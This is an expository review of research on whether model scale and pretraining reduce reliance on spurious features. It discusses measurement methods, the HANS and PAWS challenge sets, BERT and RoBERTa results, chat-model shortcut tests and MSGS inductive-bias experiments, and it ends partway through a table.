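# Whether scale and pretraining reduce reliance on spurious features

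## Spurious features, scale and how reliance is measured

A spurious feature is a property of the input that predicts the label (the answer a model has to give) in the training data but not in general. A common example comes from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019). Most pictures of cows show green pasture and most pictures of camels show desert, so a model can usually tell the two animals apart by classifying the landscape. The landscape is the spurious feature. The animal's shape is the core feature, the property that determines the correct label wherever the task comes up. A decision rule that uses the spurious feature in place of the core feature is called a shortcut.

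Suppose that 950 of 1,000 such photos, 500 of each animal, fit the rule "grass means cow, anything else means camel". The rule scores 95% on the whole set but 0% on the other 50 photos, which show cows on beaches and camels in meadows. Those 50 are counterexamples, meaning photos in which the spurious feature points to the wrong label. A model that recognised the animals themselves with 90% accuracy, whatever the background, would score five points lower than the rule on the full set, so anyone choosing between the two by ordinary test score would choose the rule.

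*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because the disease was more common at some hospitals than at others. Models have since become much larger and are trained on much broader data, but it is still unclear how far these changes reduce reliance on spurious features.

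### Kinds of training, kinds of scale

In pretraining, developers train a model on a large, general collection of text or images. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller dataset for a particular task, such as the cow and camel photos, and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. In zero-shot use, developers skip fine-tuning and give the pretrained model only a description of the task. For example, CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions, labels a photo by comparing it with phrases like "an image of a lion" (Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues, *Interpreting CLIP*, 2023). In-context learning means that a language model picks up the task from a few solved examples in its prompt, called demonstrations, without changing its weights. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out extended reasoning before it answers.

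"Scale" can refer to the number of parameters (roughly, weights), the amount of pretraining data, or test-time compute, which is the computation used to answer and depends mostly on the length of the written reasoning. These need not increase together, and a finding about one doesn't carry over to the others.

The amount of data is also different from its diversity. If someone collects a thousand times more photos from the same pastures and deserts, the grass rule still scores 95%, although the number of counterexamples rises from 50 to 50,000. Adding photos of cows in barns and in snow lowers that score. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) evaluated 204 models for ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photos. Training on more diverse data was the only intervention that improved robustness to several naturally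 occurring changes in the images, and some models trained on 100 times the standard amount of data gained no robustness. Robustness also depends on more than the dataset. Of two models trained on the same 300 million Google images, one scored 1.1 points higher on the changed images than its ordinary accuracy would suggest, and the other scored 0.23 points lower.

### Four measures

A challenge set is a test set built so that a known shortcut gives wrong answers. The 50 counterexamples would make a small one, and HANS is one for natural language inference. Accuracy on a challenge set is the simplest measure of reliance, but it means little unless it is compared with the accuracy of guessing.

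Worst-group accuracy can be measured on ordinary test data. Researchers group the examples by every combination of label and spurious feature and report the lowest accuracy among the groups. Many studies use CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, for classifying hair as blond or not. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) reports that 24% of the women in CelebA are blond, compared with only 2% of the men. A model that relies on gender will fail mainly on blond men, and because there are so few of them, these errors barely lower its average accuracy. However, researchers have to know the spurious feature in advance to define the groups.

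Paired tests come closer to a controlled experiment. The tester gives the model two versions of the same problem, such as a photo of a cow and an edited image with the same cow pasted onto sand, and records the difference in accuracy. For text, a second model can write the edited version. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to vary a suspected shortcut.

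Effective robustness deals with a different problem: better models tend to do better on everything. Taori and colleagues give the example of a model that scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on a shifted one (a test whose data differ from the training data), next to a model that scores 90% and 76%. The second wins on the shifted test and yet loses 14 points on the way there, against 5. To separate robustness from general accuracy, they fit a trend to ordinary models and ask how far a given model lies above it:

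ER(f) = acc_shifted(f) − β(acc_reference(f))

Here f is the model, acc_reference is its accuracy on ordinary test data, and β is the trend that Cohen-Wang and colleagues fit to models trained from scratch on the reference data. If β predicts 40% accuracy on the shifted test based on f's ordinary accuracy, and f scores 60%, its effective robustness is 20 points.

Researchers rescale the accuracies before fitting the trend, because accuracy stops at 100% and a straight line through raw percentages can hold only over a limited range. Equal gains also differ in size relative to the remaining errors. Going from 98% to 99% halves the errors, while going from 50% to 51% removes only 2% of them. The probit transform, the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve, stretches the ends of the scale, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 97.7% becomes about 2. The logit, the logarithm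 of the odds of a correct answer, has nearly the same effect. The fitted trend is β(x) = Φ(a·Φ⁻¹(x) + b), where Φ⁻¹ is the probit, Φ converts the result back to an accuracy, and a and b come from the fit.

On these axes, the points often fall close to a straight line. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photos, and tested them on a newly collected version of it. Changing the model's size, the length of training or the number of training examples moved models along the line rather than off it. A larger model that does better on a shifted test may therefore have only moved up the same line, which is a real gain in accuracy but not evidence that it uses the spurious feature differently.

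The measure has weaknesses. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) warns against reading much into the probit line, since a two-piece linear fit to the raw accuracies matches the ImageNet data almost as well. The choice of reference test also matters. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) compared models trained on two different image collections and reached contradictory conclusions depending on which collection supplied the reference test. A model can also gain effective robustness while losing accuracy on the shifted data. Taori and colleagues found that models hardened against deliberate pixel changes lay an average of 6.7 points above the trend on one set of video frames, but hardening ResNet-50 models, a standard architecture, lowered their accuracy on those frames by an average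 of 8.5 points.

The linear trend can fail where spurious correlations are strong, which is the case that matters here. Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, trained 500 models on each of several datasets and plotted accuracy on the rare group against accuracy on the common one. The points lay on a curve that bent more as the spurious correlation grew stronger, and over part of the range, higher accuracy on the common group came with lower accuracy on the rare one. It is therefore worth checking that the trend holds before computing a model's distance from it, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues consider only cases where it does.

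### Why scale might help, and why it might not

The optimistic argument is that broad pretraining data should contain many more counterexamples to spurious correlations than a dataset collected for one task. For example, if grass appears in only 80% of cow photos, the photos without it show that grass cannot be what "cow" means. *Learning explanations that are hard to vary* (2020) points out that a single dataset already contains enough information to work this out. However, under the same strict standard, a few mislabelled photos would count as evidence against the cow's own features.

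Broad data should also supply better features, and the cow photos show how much that could matter. Suppose a model identifies the animal's shape correctly 90% of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to the background. When shape and background disagree, the background is right in about 68% of cases, so the most accurate rule is to follow the background. If the model instead identifies shapes correctly 99% of the time, the shape is right in about 84% of disagreements, and the most accurate rule is to follow the shape. Accuracy on the 50 counterexamples rises from 0% to 99%, although the training photos are the same. Real networks weigh graded evidence, so the switch would be less abrupt, but it still seems right that a model relies less on a substitute when it can easily identify the core feature.

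Arjovsky and colleagues are more pessimistic because of the training objective. They write that minimising training error leads machines into "recklessly absorbing all the correlations found in training data". In their simplest example, X₁ causes Y with random noise of variance σ², and Y causes X₂ with noise of variance 1. The best prediction of Y from both puts a weight of 1/(σ² + 1) on X₁, the cause, and σ²/(σ² + 1) on X₂, the effect. When σ² = 10, the weights are 0.09 on the cause and 0.91 on the effect. The prediction then fails if something disturbs the link from Y to X₂. Ten times more data from the same source would only estimate the same weights more precisely, and a bigger model would reach the same optimum.

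The mathematics is sound in both arguments, but they differ over whether the core feature is sufficient by itself. In the cow example, shape determines every label, so each counterexample counts against relying on grass. In the other, X₁ leaves part of Y unexplained, and X₂ supplies the missing information. Formal definitions differ on the same point. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) calls a feature spurious when its relation to the label changes between training and test, and focuses on tasks where the core feature predicts the training labels perfectly. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, require the feature to carry information in training that the core feature lacks. Taken literally, that excludes grass. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary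 Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still has no unified formal definition. The looser sense from the opening paragraph fits most experiments.

Even when the core feature is sufficient, a network may not learn it. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that, early in training, a simplified network learns a frequent and strong spurious feature faster than the core feature. A large network could then memorise the 50 counterexamples individually, reach 100% accuracy on the training photos and still apply the grass rule to every new photo. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) shows that relying on a spurious correlation can improve accuracy on data like the training data, so ordinary tests do little to discourage it. Geirhos and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adding orders of magnitude more data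 does not eliminate the opportunities for shortcuts.

Fine-tuning data can also introduce new spurious correlations after pretraining. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) found such correlations in versions of the language model Tülu 3 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. A prompt of a few lines can introduce one too, if every demonstration with the answer "yes" happens to be longer than those with the answer "no".

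### What a drop in accuracy can mean

A model that scores 95% on ordinary photos and 60% on a challenge set may have relied on a spurious feature, such as grass in the background. The challenge photos may also be harder. Classifiers lose accuracy on ImageNet-V2, a careful re-creation of the ImageNet test set, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues repeat its creators' suggestion that the new set contains more difficult images. Taori and colleagues cite evidence that people do about equally well on both sets, so any extra difficulty would have to affect models more than people.

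A model can also fail on unfamiliar input without relying on a shortcut. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call a shift in-support if it only changes how often familiar kinds of input occur, for example when indoor dogs go from rare to common. They call a shift out-of-support if it brings inputs that the training data could not reasonably have contained, such as night-time photos for a model trained on daylight photos. Such a model can fail because its features stop working in the dark.

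Sometimes the alteration also changes the correct answer. Tanaka and colleagues studied models that predict which of two optimisation algorithms will do better on a numerical problem. They stretched the problem's values while keeping their order, which does not affect algorithms that only compare values. For a pair of such algorithms, the model's R² (the share of variation it explains) fell from 0.85 to 0.23. The correct predictions had not changed, so the drop showed that the model had relied on a shortcut. For algorithms that use the size of the values, the correct predictions changed too, so a drop could equally mean that the model had failed to track the change.

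A model may score lower on a new version of a published problem because it has memorised the original. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that language models score higher on public maths tests than on equivalent unpublished ones, and that the gap correlates with the probability the model assigns to the public test's text. Memorisation is a different fault from relying on a cue such as grass, and it needs a different remedy. The way a test was built can also cause a drop by itself. ImageNet-A, for example, includes only images that a ResNet-50 had misclassified, so that model was guaranteed to score poorly.

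The pattern of errors is usually better evidence of reliance than the size of the drop in accuracy. Guessing would get about 25 of the 50 counterexamples right, while the grass rule would get none. If the model's answer changes when only the background changes, difficulty and unfamiliarity become much less plausible explanations, especially when both backgrounds were common in training. A high score can also be misleading. Geirhos and colleagues recount that the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common-sense reasoning designed to rule out shortcuts, contained more of them than its designers had foreseen.

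## Word overlap in language inference, from BERT to chat models

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A model reads a premise and a hypothesis and picks one of three labels: entailment if the premise makes the hypothesis true, contradiction if it makes it false, and neutral if it does neither. The core feature is the relation between the two meanings, so the label should not be predictable from either sentence alone.

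Most of the training data in this field comes from two datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI (MNLI). MNLI has about 393,000 training examples. For both datasets, crowd workers read a premise, such as a photo caption, and wrote three hypotheses, one for each label. People who write so many sentences to order fall into habits, and a model can learn those habits instead of the task.

### Annotation artifacts

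Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, tested for such habits by training a simple text classifier to predict the label from the hypothesis alone. The classifier scored 67% on SNLI and about 53% on MNLI, compared with about 34% and 35% for always choosing the most common label, even though it could not compare the hypothesis with the premise. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) cites work by Poliak and colleagues, whose hypothesis-only models beat the most-common-label baseline on six of ten NLI datasets.

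Researchers call these clues annotation artifacts. Workers who needed a contradiction often wrote "nobody" or "never". For an entailed hypothesis, they often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal", and for a neutral one, they often added a reason or purpose. In SNLI, the word "cat" is also associated with contradiction, probably because so many of the captions describe dogs. Some of these habits may come from the instructions, whose sample entailed hypothesis contained "animals" and "outdoors". Both "animal" and "outdoors" are among the strongest markers of entailment.

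Word overlap probably has a similar origin, since the quickest way to write an entailed sentence is to delete a few words from the premise. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses contain only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of other hypotheses. With the three labels equally common, predicting entailment whenever every word of the hypothesis is in the premise would be right about 96% of the time. This rule applies to few examples, but a model that followed it would lose almost no accuracy.

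Gururangan and colleagues also split the test sets by whether the hypothesis-only classifier had answered correctly. The best full NLI model they tried scored 93.4% on the "easy" part of SNLI and 72.7% on the "hard" part. The gap suggests that the model relies on artifacts, but the hard examples could also be harder for other reasons. Deleting the easy examples from the training data doesn't solve the problem. Removing every contradiction that contains "no", for example, makes "no" a sign of the other two labels.

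### HANS and PAWS

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a challenge set called HANS to isolate three versions of the overlap shortcut. In the broadest version, a model assumes that a premise entails any hypothesis made from its words. The second version requires those words to be a continuous stretch of the premise, and the third requires them to form a complete grammatical unit, such as a clause. Here is a pair that the first version gets wrong:

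- Premise: The doctor was paid by the actor.
- Hypothesis: The doctor paid the actor.

HANS has 30,000 such pairs. McCoy and colleagues wrote ten sentence templates for each of the three versions of the shortcut and generated 1,000 pairs from each template. The shortcut gives the right answer in half of the templates and the wrong one in the rest, so a model that always answers "entailment" scores 50%. The researchers also ruled out some other explanations for failure. Every noun is a plausible subject or object of its verb, so a model cannot pick out the false hypotheses by their oddness. Where a pair depends on how a particular verb works, that verb appears at least 50 times in MNLI in each relevant construction.

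The team fine-tuned four models on MNLI, including BERT, a language model that Google had pretrained to predict hidden words in a large body of text. BERT scored 84% on MNLI. On the HANS counterexamples, all four models did much worse than chance, with accuracy below 10% in most cases. When the hypothesis swapped subject and object ("The judge called the lawyer", "The lawyer called the judge"), BERT got 0%. Difficulty doesn't explain this pattern well, because crowd workers, who found HANS harder than MNLI and scored only 76%, did about equally well whether the right answer was entailment (75%) or not (77%). Three linguists averaged 97%.

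BERT could probably represent the grammar it needed, since earlier tests had shown that it matches verbs with their subjects well, which requires telling subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues concluded that MNLI had too few examples that would train BERT to use this grammar for inference. They counted 2,158 training examples that supported the overlap shortcut and 261 that contradicted it. Of the contradicting examples, 133 had a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis ("I don't care", "I care"), and a model can fit those with a separate rule about negation while keeping the overlap rule.

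PAWS tests a similar shortcut on a different task, deciding whether two sentences are paraphrases. Its authors, Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019), in *PAWS*, started from the Quora Question Pairs (QQP), a collection of some 400,000 pairs. Only about 1,000 of these contain exactly the same words in both questions, and 80% of those are paraphrases. To make counterexamples, the authors labelled each word of a sentence by its grammatical type and had a language model refill the slots with the sentence's own words, keeping the result if it still sounded natural. One pair reads:

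- Can a bad person become good?
- Can a good person become bad?

Swapping words mostly changes the meaning, so PAWS also includes true paraphrases of Wikipedia sentences, made by translating them into German and back. Five people judged each pair, and the dataset includes only those on which at least four agreed. BERT fine-tuned on QQP scored above 90% on ordinary QQP pairs but 33% on PAWS-QQP, the part of PAWS built from QQP. About 31% of PAWS-QQP pairs are paraphrases, so a model that called every pair a paraphrase would score about the same as BERT did.

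Adding training data similar to the test set helped in both cases. BERT reached 85% with about 12,000 PAWS pairs added to its training set, and most models did very well on HANS after training on MNLI plus 30,000 examples from the HANS templates. However, McCoy and colleagues repeated the HANS experiment with some templates left out of training. When the training data included passive premises that did not entail their hypotheses but none that did, BERT scored 0% on passive premises that did. It had apparently learned another shortcut, that a passive premise means "not entailment".

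### What pretraining contributed

BERT had done somewhat less badly than the other three models on the lexical overlap pairs. It was the only one pretrained on a very large amount of text, but its architecture differed too, and McCoy and colleagues could not tell which difference mattered. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) separated the two in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* by training BERT-base from random weights. They compared it with the pretrained BERT-base (110 million parameters) and BERT-large (340 million), and with two sizes of RoBERTa, which has the same architecture but saw ten times as much text. They fine-tuned each model for 20 passes through the training data (epochs) and averaged the results over five random seeds.

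| Model | Pretraining text | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS-QQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base from scratch | none | 67.9 | 49.9 | 83.0 | 40.6 |
| BERT-base | 16 GB | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| BERT-large | 16 GB | 86.2 | 71.4 | 91.3 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | about 160 GB | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | about 160 GB | 89.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 39.5 |

Accuracy on HANS improved with both model size and more pretraining data. Tripling the parameters of BERT added 8.9 points, and going from BERT-base to RoBERTa-base added 11.6. RoBERTa's developers changed the training procedure as well as the amount of text, so the second gain isn't purely an effect of data. Accuracy on MNLI rose in the same order, and five models are too few to show whether the gain on HANS exceeds what better general accuracy would predict.

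The scores in the HANS column also look better than they are, because always answering "entailment" would score 50%. If the models got nearly all the entailed pairs right, as BERT did in the original study, BERT-base got about 25% of the counterexamples right and RoBERTa-large about 54%. Pretraining barely helped on PAWS-QQP. The best model, RoBERTa-base, scored only two points higher than the model without pretraining, and BERT-base scored lower than both.

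Pretraining might have helped on HANS in two ways. A model could have learned from general text that word order affects meaning and applied this to inference without needing counterexamples in the fine-tuning data, or it could still need them but make better use of them. To find out which, Tu and colleagues removed counterexamples from the fine-tuning set, MNLI, which by their count contains 727 pairs in which every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise and the label is not entailment. They ranked all the non-entailment pairs by overlap and removed progressively more of them, starting with the highest overlap. Accuracy on HANS fell steadily, while removing the same number of random examples did not lower it. With 6.4% removed, most of the pretrained models were close to chance and no better than models without pretraining. RoBERTa-large took slightly more removals to fall that far.

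The 6.4% appears to be a share of the whole training set, which would be about 25,000 examples, far more than the 727. If so, most of the removed pairs must have had high but incomplete overlap. The experiment is strong evidence against the idea that these models learned to resist the shortcut from pretraining alone, but it doesn't show that a few hundred examples caused the whole effect.

A much larger model behaved similarly. In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, which has about 60 times as many parameters as BERT-base, on MNLI. They then fine-tuned it on generated examples, selected so that every entailed pair had full overlap and no other pair did. Its accuracy on the overlap counterexamples in HANS dropped towards zero. Generated examples without this selection had no such consistent effect. The selected data made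 overlap a perfect predictor of the label, a harsher condition than the one Tu and colleagues created, but the result shows that seven billion parameters and far more pretraining text did not protect the model from a strongly biased dataset.

#### Why PAWS was harder

Tu and colleagues counted 247 counterexamples in QQP too, so the lack of progress on PAWS needs an explanation. They fine-tuned the models directly on increasing amounts of each challenge set, up to 11,990 examples. On HANS, every model quickly reached 100%. On PAWS-QQP, accuracy rose slowly and only reached about 90% with all the data. PAWS sentences are longer than those in HANS (20.7 words on average, against 9.2) and grammatically more complex, and accuracy was lower on the longer and more complex sentences.

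The authors infer that different shortcuts take different numbers of counterexamples to unlearn, and that QQP has too few for this one. That seems right, though the comparison probably exaggerates the difference because HANS comes from 30 templates, and a model can reach 100% by learning those without learning much about word order in general.

#### Counterexamples take longer to learn

Three or four epochs of fine-tuning are usually enough for these tasks. BERT-base's accuracy on ordinary MNLI and QQP examples leveled off after about three, but its accuracy on HANS and PAWS-QQP kept rising until around the tenth. Differences in training length explain some of the disagreement between studies. The BERT-base that McCoy and colleagues tested scored 53.8% on HANS overall, while the same architecture reached 62.5% with the longer training.

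Tu and colleagues then tracked the non-entailment pairs in MNLI with at least 80% word overlap. The model took more than 15 epochs to fit the ones in the training set, much longer than for the average example. Accuracy also rose on unseen pairs of this kind, so the model wasn't just memorising exceptions. If training stops when accuracy on the ordinary test set levels off, the model will rely on overlap more than it has to, and this won't be visible in its ordinary test accuracy.

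### The same models in 2026

A dataset can contain a correlation that a model doesn't use, and a low HANS score gives little information about other artifacts. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tests separately whether a pattern predicts labels in the dataset and whether a classifier relies on it. A language model reads MNLI examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that detects the pattern. Statistical tests then select the patterns that predict a label. A second program rewrites examples to remove the pattern while preserving the correct answer, and Ravuru and Srivastava measure how much the classifier's prediction changes. In an audit of 100 rewritten examples, 94 kept their correct label.

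Ten patterns passed the statistical tests, including three forms of word overlap and the hypothesis's length and use of negation. BERT-base relied on nine of them and RoBERTa-base on six. Three patterns associated with contradiction affected BERT but not RoBERTa, although both were trained on the same data. Neither model used the combination of "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, even though it raised the odds of its label tenfold. The individual effects may be smaller than measured, since the rewriting often removed several patterns at once.

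Ravuru and Srivastava also used the patterns to reduce the models' reliance on them. Their best method raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from about 52% to 65%, and RoBERTa's from 74.5% to 78.6%. However, RoBERTa's better pretraining did not give it an advantage over BERT on a dataset of online comments, where mentions of demographic groups correlate with toxicity. After ordinary training, its worst-group accuracy there was 55.7%, compared with 59.0% for BERT. This also fits the broader claim that pretraining does not repair bias in a dataset.

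### Chat models without fine-tuning

Chat models can do NLI from a prompt, without fine-tuning on MNLI. That removes the most obvious source of the overlap shortcut, though a model could still learn it from pretraining, instruction tuning or the examples in its prompt. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested eight models on Shortcut Suite, a set of tests they assembled for *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* They varied whether the prompt included solved examples and whether the model wrote out its reasoning before answering. Three of the tests come from HANS and have 3,000 pairs each.

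The worst drop they highlight is for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Given three solved examples, it scored 61.7% on ordinary MNLI pairs and 9.3% on HANS counterexamples such as "Unless the president saw the professor, the student waited", which does not entail "The student waited". The 52.4-point difference mixes two scales, because MNLI has three labels and HANS has two. But 9.3% is far below the roughly 67% that choosing among the three labels at random would score on these counterexamples, since both "neutral" and "contradiction" count as correct. The solved examples seem to have lowered the score, as the model got 40.2% on the same counterexamples without them.

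The authors also report that larger models rely on shortcuts more. Their evidence includes three sizes of LLaMA2-Chat, whose accuracy on the HANS counterexamples was as follows when the prompt contained solved examples:

| Prompt | Version of the shortcut | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | Any words from the premise | 75.3 | 48.5 | 3.6 |
| Answer only | A continuous stretch | 59.5 | 12.4 | 3.1 |
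| Answer only | A grammatical unit | 33.1 | 12.1 | 1.6 |
| Written reasoning | Any words from the premise | 34.9 | 51.1 | 66.2 |
| Written reasoning | A continuous stretch | 37.7 | 37.2 | 54.0 |
| Written reasoning | A grammatical unit | 42.1 | 32.6 | 38.4 |

Without written reasoning, the largest model answered "entailment" to nearly everything in HANS. A general preference for that word can't fully explain this, because the model scored 57.8% on ordinary MNLI pairs, where always choosing one label would have scored 33%. The smallest model may seem robust partly because it handled the task poorly. It scored only 40.2% on ordinary pairs, and its answers on the last two versions of the shortcut were close to guesswork. On the first version, though, it got 66.5% of the entailed pairs and 75.3% of the others right, which is better than guessing and much better than the 70B model did.

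The trend is weaker than the headline suggests. Without solved examples, the 13B model was the worst on two of the three versions, and the 70B model did better than the 7B on those two. Written reasoning reversed the order clearly for the first version, roughly for the second and not for the third. Even with written reasoning, GPT-3.5-Turbo got only 22.0% of its worst counterexamples right. In one example that Yuan and colleagues print, Gemini-Pro used the shortcut in its step-by-step reasoning, stating that "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers" means that the professor recommended the bankers.

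The choice of model also mattered more than size. Mistral-7B, with no solved examples and no written reasoning, got between 74% and 96% of the counterexamples right, far more than LLaMA2-Chat-70B. GPT-4 did best overall, scoring 100%, 73.5% and 80.0% on the three versions under the same conditions. HANS has been public since 2019, so some chat models may have been trained on it, which would inflate their scores.

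GPT-4 did much worse on another of the tests. Yuan and colleagues took ordinary MNLI pairs and added a phrase with a negation to the hypothesis, such as "and green is not red". The phrase is true regardless of the premise, so the label should stay the same, but GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3%. Solved examples with written reasoning raised it to 67.3%. Some of the phrases, like "and history never change", are not obviously true, so a careful reader might change the answer to "neutral". Even so, a model that handles word overlap well can still be misled by negation, one of the oldest known artifacts in NLI data.

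### Shortcuts that come from pretraining

The overlap shortcut could in principle come from training on a narrow dataset, in which case broader data would correct it. In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) trace two shortcuts to the broad data itself. They tested LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B, giving each model four solved examples with explanations. The first two sentences of each test item contained the same names and differed only in the verb phrase, which alone determined the answer.

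The first shortcut is to predict entailment because the hypothesis matches something the model learned in pretraining. For instance, "George Bush resided in Texas" does not entail that he is a politician from Texas, but a model trained on text about him may predict that it does. To measure this, McKenna and colleagues replaced the verb phrase of each premise with a random one, so that hardly any hypothesis still followed, and separately asked the models whether each hypothesis was true. The models were about twice as likely to wrongly predict entailment when they had labeled the hypothesis true (1.9 times for LLaMA, 2.2 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for PaLM). In a manual check, 9.6% of the random premises happened to entail their hypothesis, too few to account for most of the errors.

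Changing the names gave further evidence. "India exports tons of rice" entails "India exports rice", and the same holds for any other place and food. But GPT-3.5 recognised 92.3% of true entailments with the original names, 55.3% with other well-known names of the same type, and 66.5% with rare names. The models had apparently used the names to retrieve memorised information, and they reasoned less well about a new statement when the names in it were more common in their training data.

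The second shortcut uses word frequency. Specific terms tend to be rarer than general ones, and a specific statement often entails a general one, as "sprint" entails "run". A model can therefore guess "entailment" whenever the premise uses a rarer phrase than the hypothesis. In a test that again used random premises, and replaced names with placeholders such as "location X", the three models were 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to falsely claim entailment when the premise used the rarer phrase. The frequency estimates came from Google's collection of scanned books, a rough substitute for the models' training data.

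Either shortcut can lower a model's score sharply. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect classifier scores 100, GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 on items where its memory matched the correct label and 10.8 on items where it did not. LLaMA's score fell from 65.5 to 8.1 and PaLM's from 79.1 to 31.5. On RTE-1, an older and less controlled NLI test, PaLM lost only 3.7 points while GPT-3.5 lost 37.1, so the effect depends a good deal on the model and the test. Instructing the models to ignore what they remembered changed little. LLaMA and PaLM had not been instruction-tuned, so McKenna and colleagues attribute both shortcuts to pretraining.

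This complicates the case for broad data. More text exposes a model to more ways of rearranging words, but also to more facts it can remember. A remembered fact is a spurious feature in language inference, where the answer should depend only on what follows from the premise.

### Evidence from newer models

Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri (2025), in *Metaphor and Large Language Models*, tested models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Gemma 3 and Mistral families on inferences from metaphorical sentences. In most of the available datasets, the hypothesis repeats the premise with only the metaphor replaced, so the two share most of their words. The researchers had another model completely rewrite the metaphorical sentences in literal language. Accuracy should have risen if metaphor were the main difficulty, but for Qwen2.5-72B it fell from 95.0% to 87.6% on one dataset built by replacement, and by less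 than two points on a dataset of more natural text. They conclude that overlap and sentence length influence the models more than metaphor does. However, they kept the original labels after the automatic rewriting, so some of the loss may come from sentences whose meaning had changed. Several of the smaller models improved on some of the literal versions.

Word overlap also affects how models represent sentences internally. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and several embedding models (models trained to represent similar texts by similar lists of numbers). They checked whether a sentence's representation was closer to that of a paraphrase than to that of a distractor, which shared many of the sentence's words but meant something else. Distractors caused errors at every depth of the network,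 though fewer in the later layers. Instruction tuning improved the later layers but did not remove the problem. The embedding models separated sentences almost perfectly when only a name differed, but struggled when the difference was in an attribute or in who did what to whom, which is what HANS and PAWS test. These results measure distances between internal representations, and a model can still answer correctly if it uses other information in them.

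Neither study used HANS, and there appear to be no published HANS results for 2026 frontier systems. Of the models discussed here, GPT-4 in the 2024 tests is the closest to those systems. A high score from a newer system would be hard to interpret because the 30 templates have been public for seven years. New pairs would be more informative, especially if they combined overlap with negation or with a hypothesis that the model would label true without the premise.

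## Ambiguous training examples and the features a pretrained model prefers

MNLI contains a few counterexamples to the overlap shortcut, so a model's score on HANS depends both on how much evidence it had against the shortcut and on which feature it tends to use. To measure that tendency separately, researchers fine-tune a model on data with no counterexamples, so that a rule based on either of two features fits every training example. In the test set, the two features always predict different labels, so each answer shows which rule the model adopted. With the cow photos, training would use only cows on grass and camels on sand, and the test would use cows on sand and camels on grass.

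Ambiguous data doesn't favour the core feature over the spurious one, so if a model prefers the core feature, that preference must come from another source, such as the architecture, the training procedure or pretraining. Researchers call this kind of preference an inductive bias.

### Grammar against surface features

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, tested how much pretraining it takes before a model prefers grammatical features. Their test, MSGS, has 20 classification tasks, each of which pairs one of four grammatical features with one of five surface features. In one task, the grammatical feature is whether the main verb is in the "-ing" form, and the surface feature is whether the sentence contains "the". Two of the training sentences are:

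- Label 1: These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed the vase.
- Label 0: These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying some vase.

The main verb is "hating" in one and "hated" in the other, and only the sentence labelled 1 contains "the". The matching test sentences reverse the surface feature:

- Label 1: These reports that all students built that school were impressing some children.
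- Label 0: These reports that all students were building the school had impressed some children.

A model that identifies the main verb gets both right, while a model that looks for "the" gets both wrong. Looking for any "-ing" verb doesn't work either, because the sentences labelled 0 have one in a subordinate clause. The test sentences also come from different templates, so a model can't succeed by recognising a familiar pattern.

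The score is the correlation between the model's answers and the grammatical labels. It is 1 if the model always follows grammar, −1 if it always follows the surface feature, and 0 if it shows no preference. Warstadt and colleagues also fine-tuned every model on each feature alone and discarded results where the model failed to learn one of the two, so a low score can't simply mean the model was unable to detect the grammatical feature.

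They pretrained 12 RoBERTa models from scratch, three on each of four amounts of text, and added the public RoBERTa-base, which was pretrained on about 30 billion words. They then repeated the fine-tuning with 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training examples replaced by counterexamples to the surface rule. The table shows how many counterexamples the models needed to favor grammar over the surface feature across the 20 tasks.

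| Words of pretraining text | Share of counterexamples needed |
|---|---|
| 1 million | more than 1% |
| 10 million | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 100 million | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| about 30 billion | often none |

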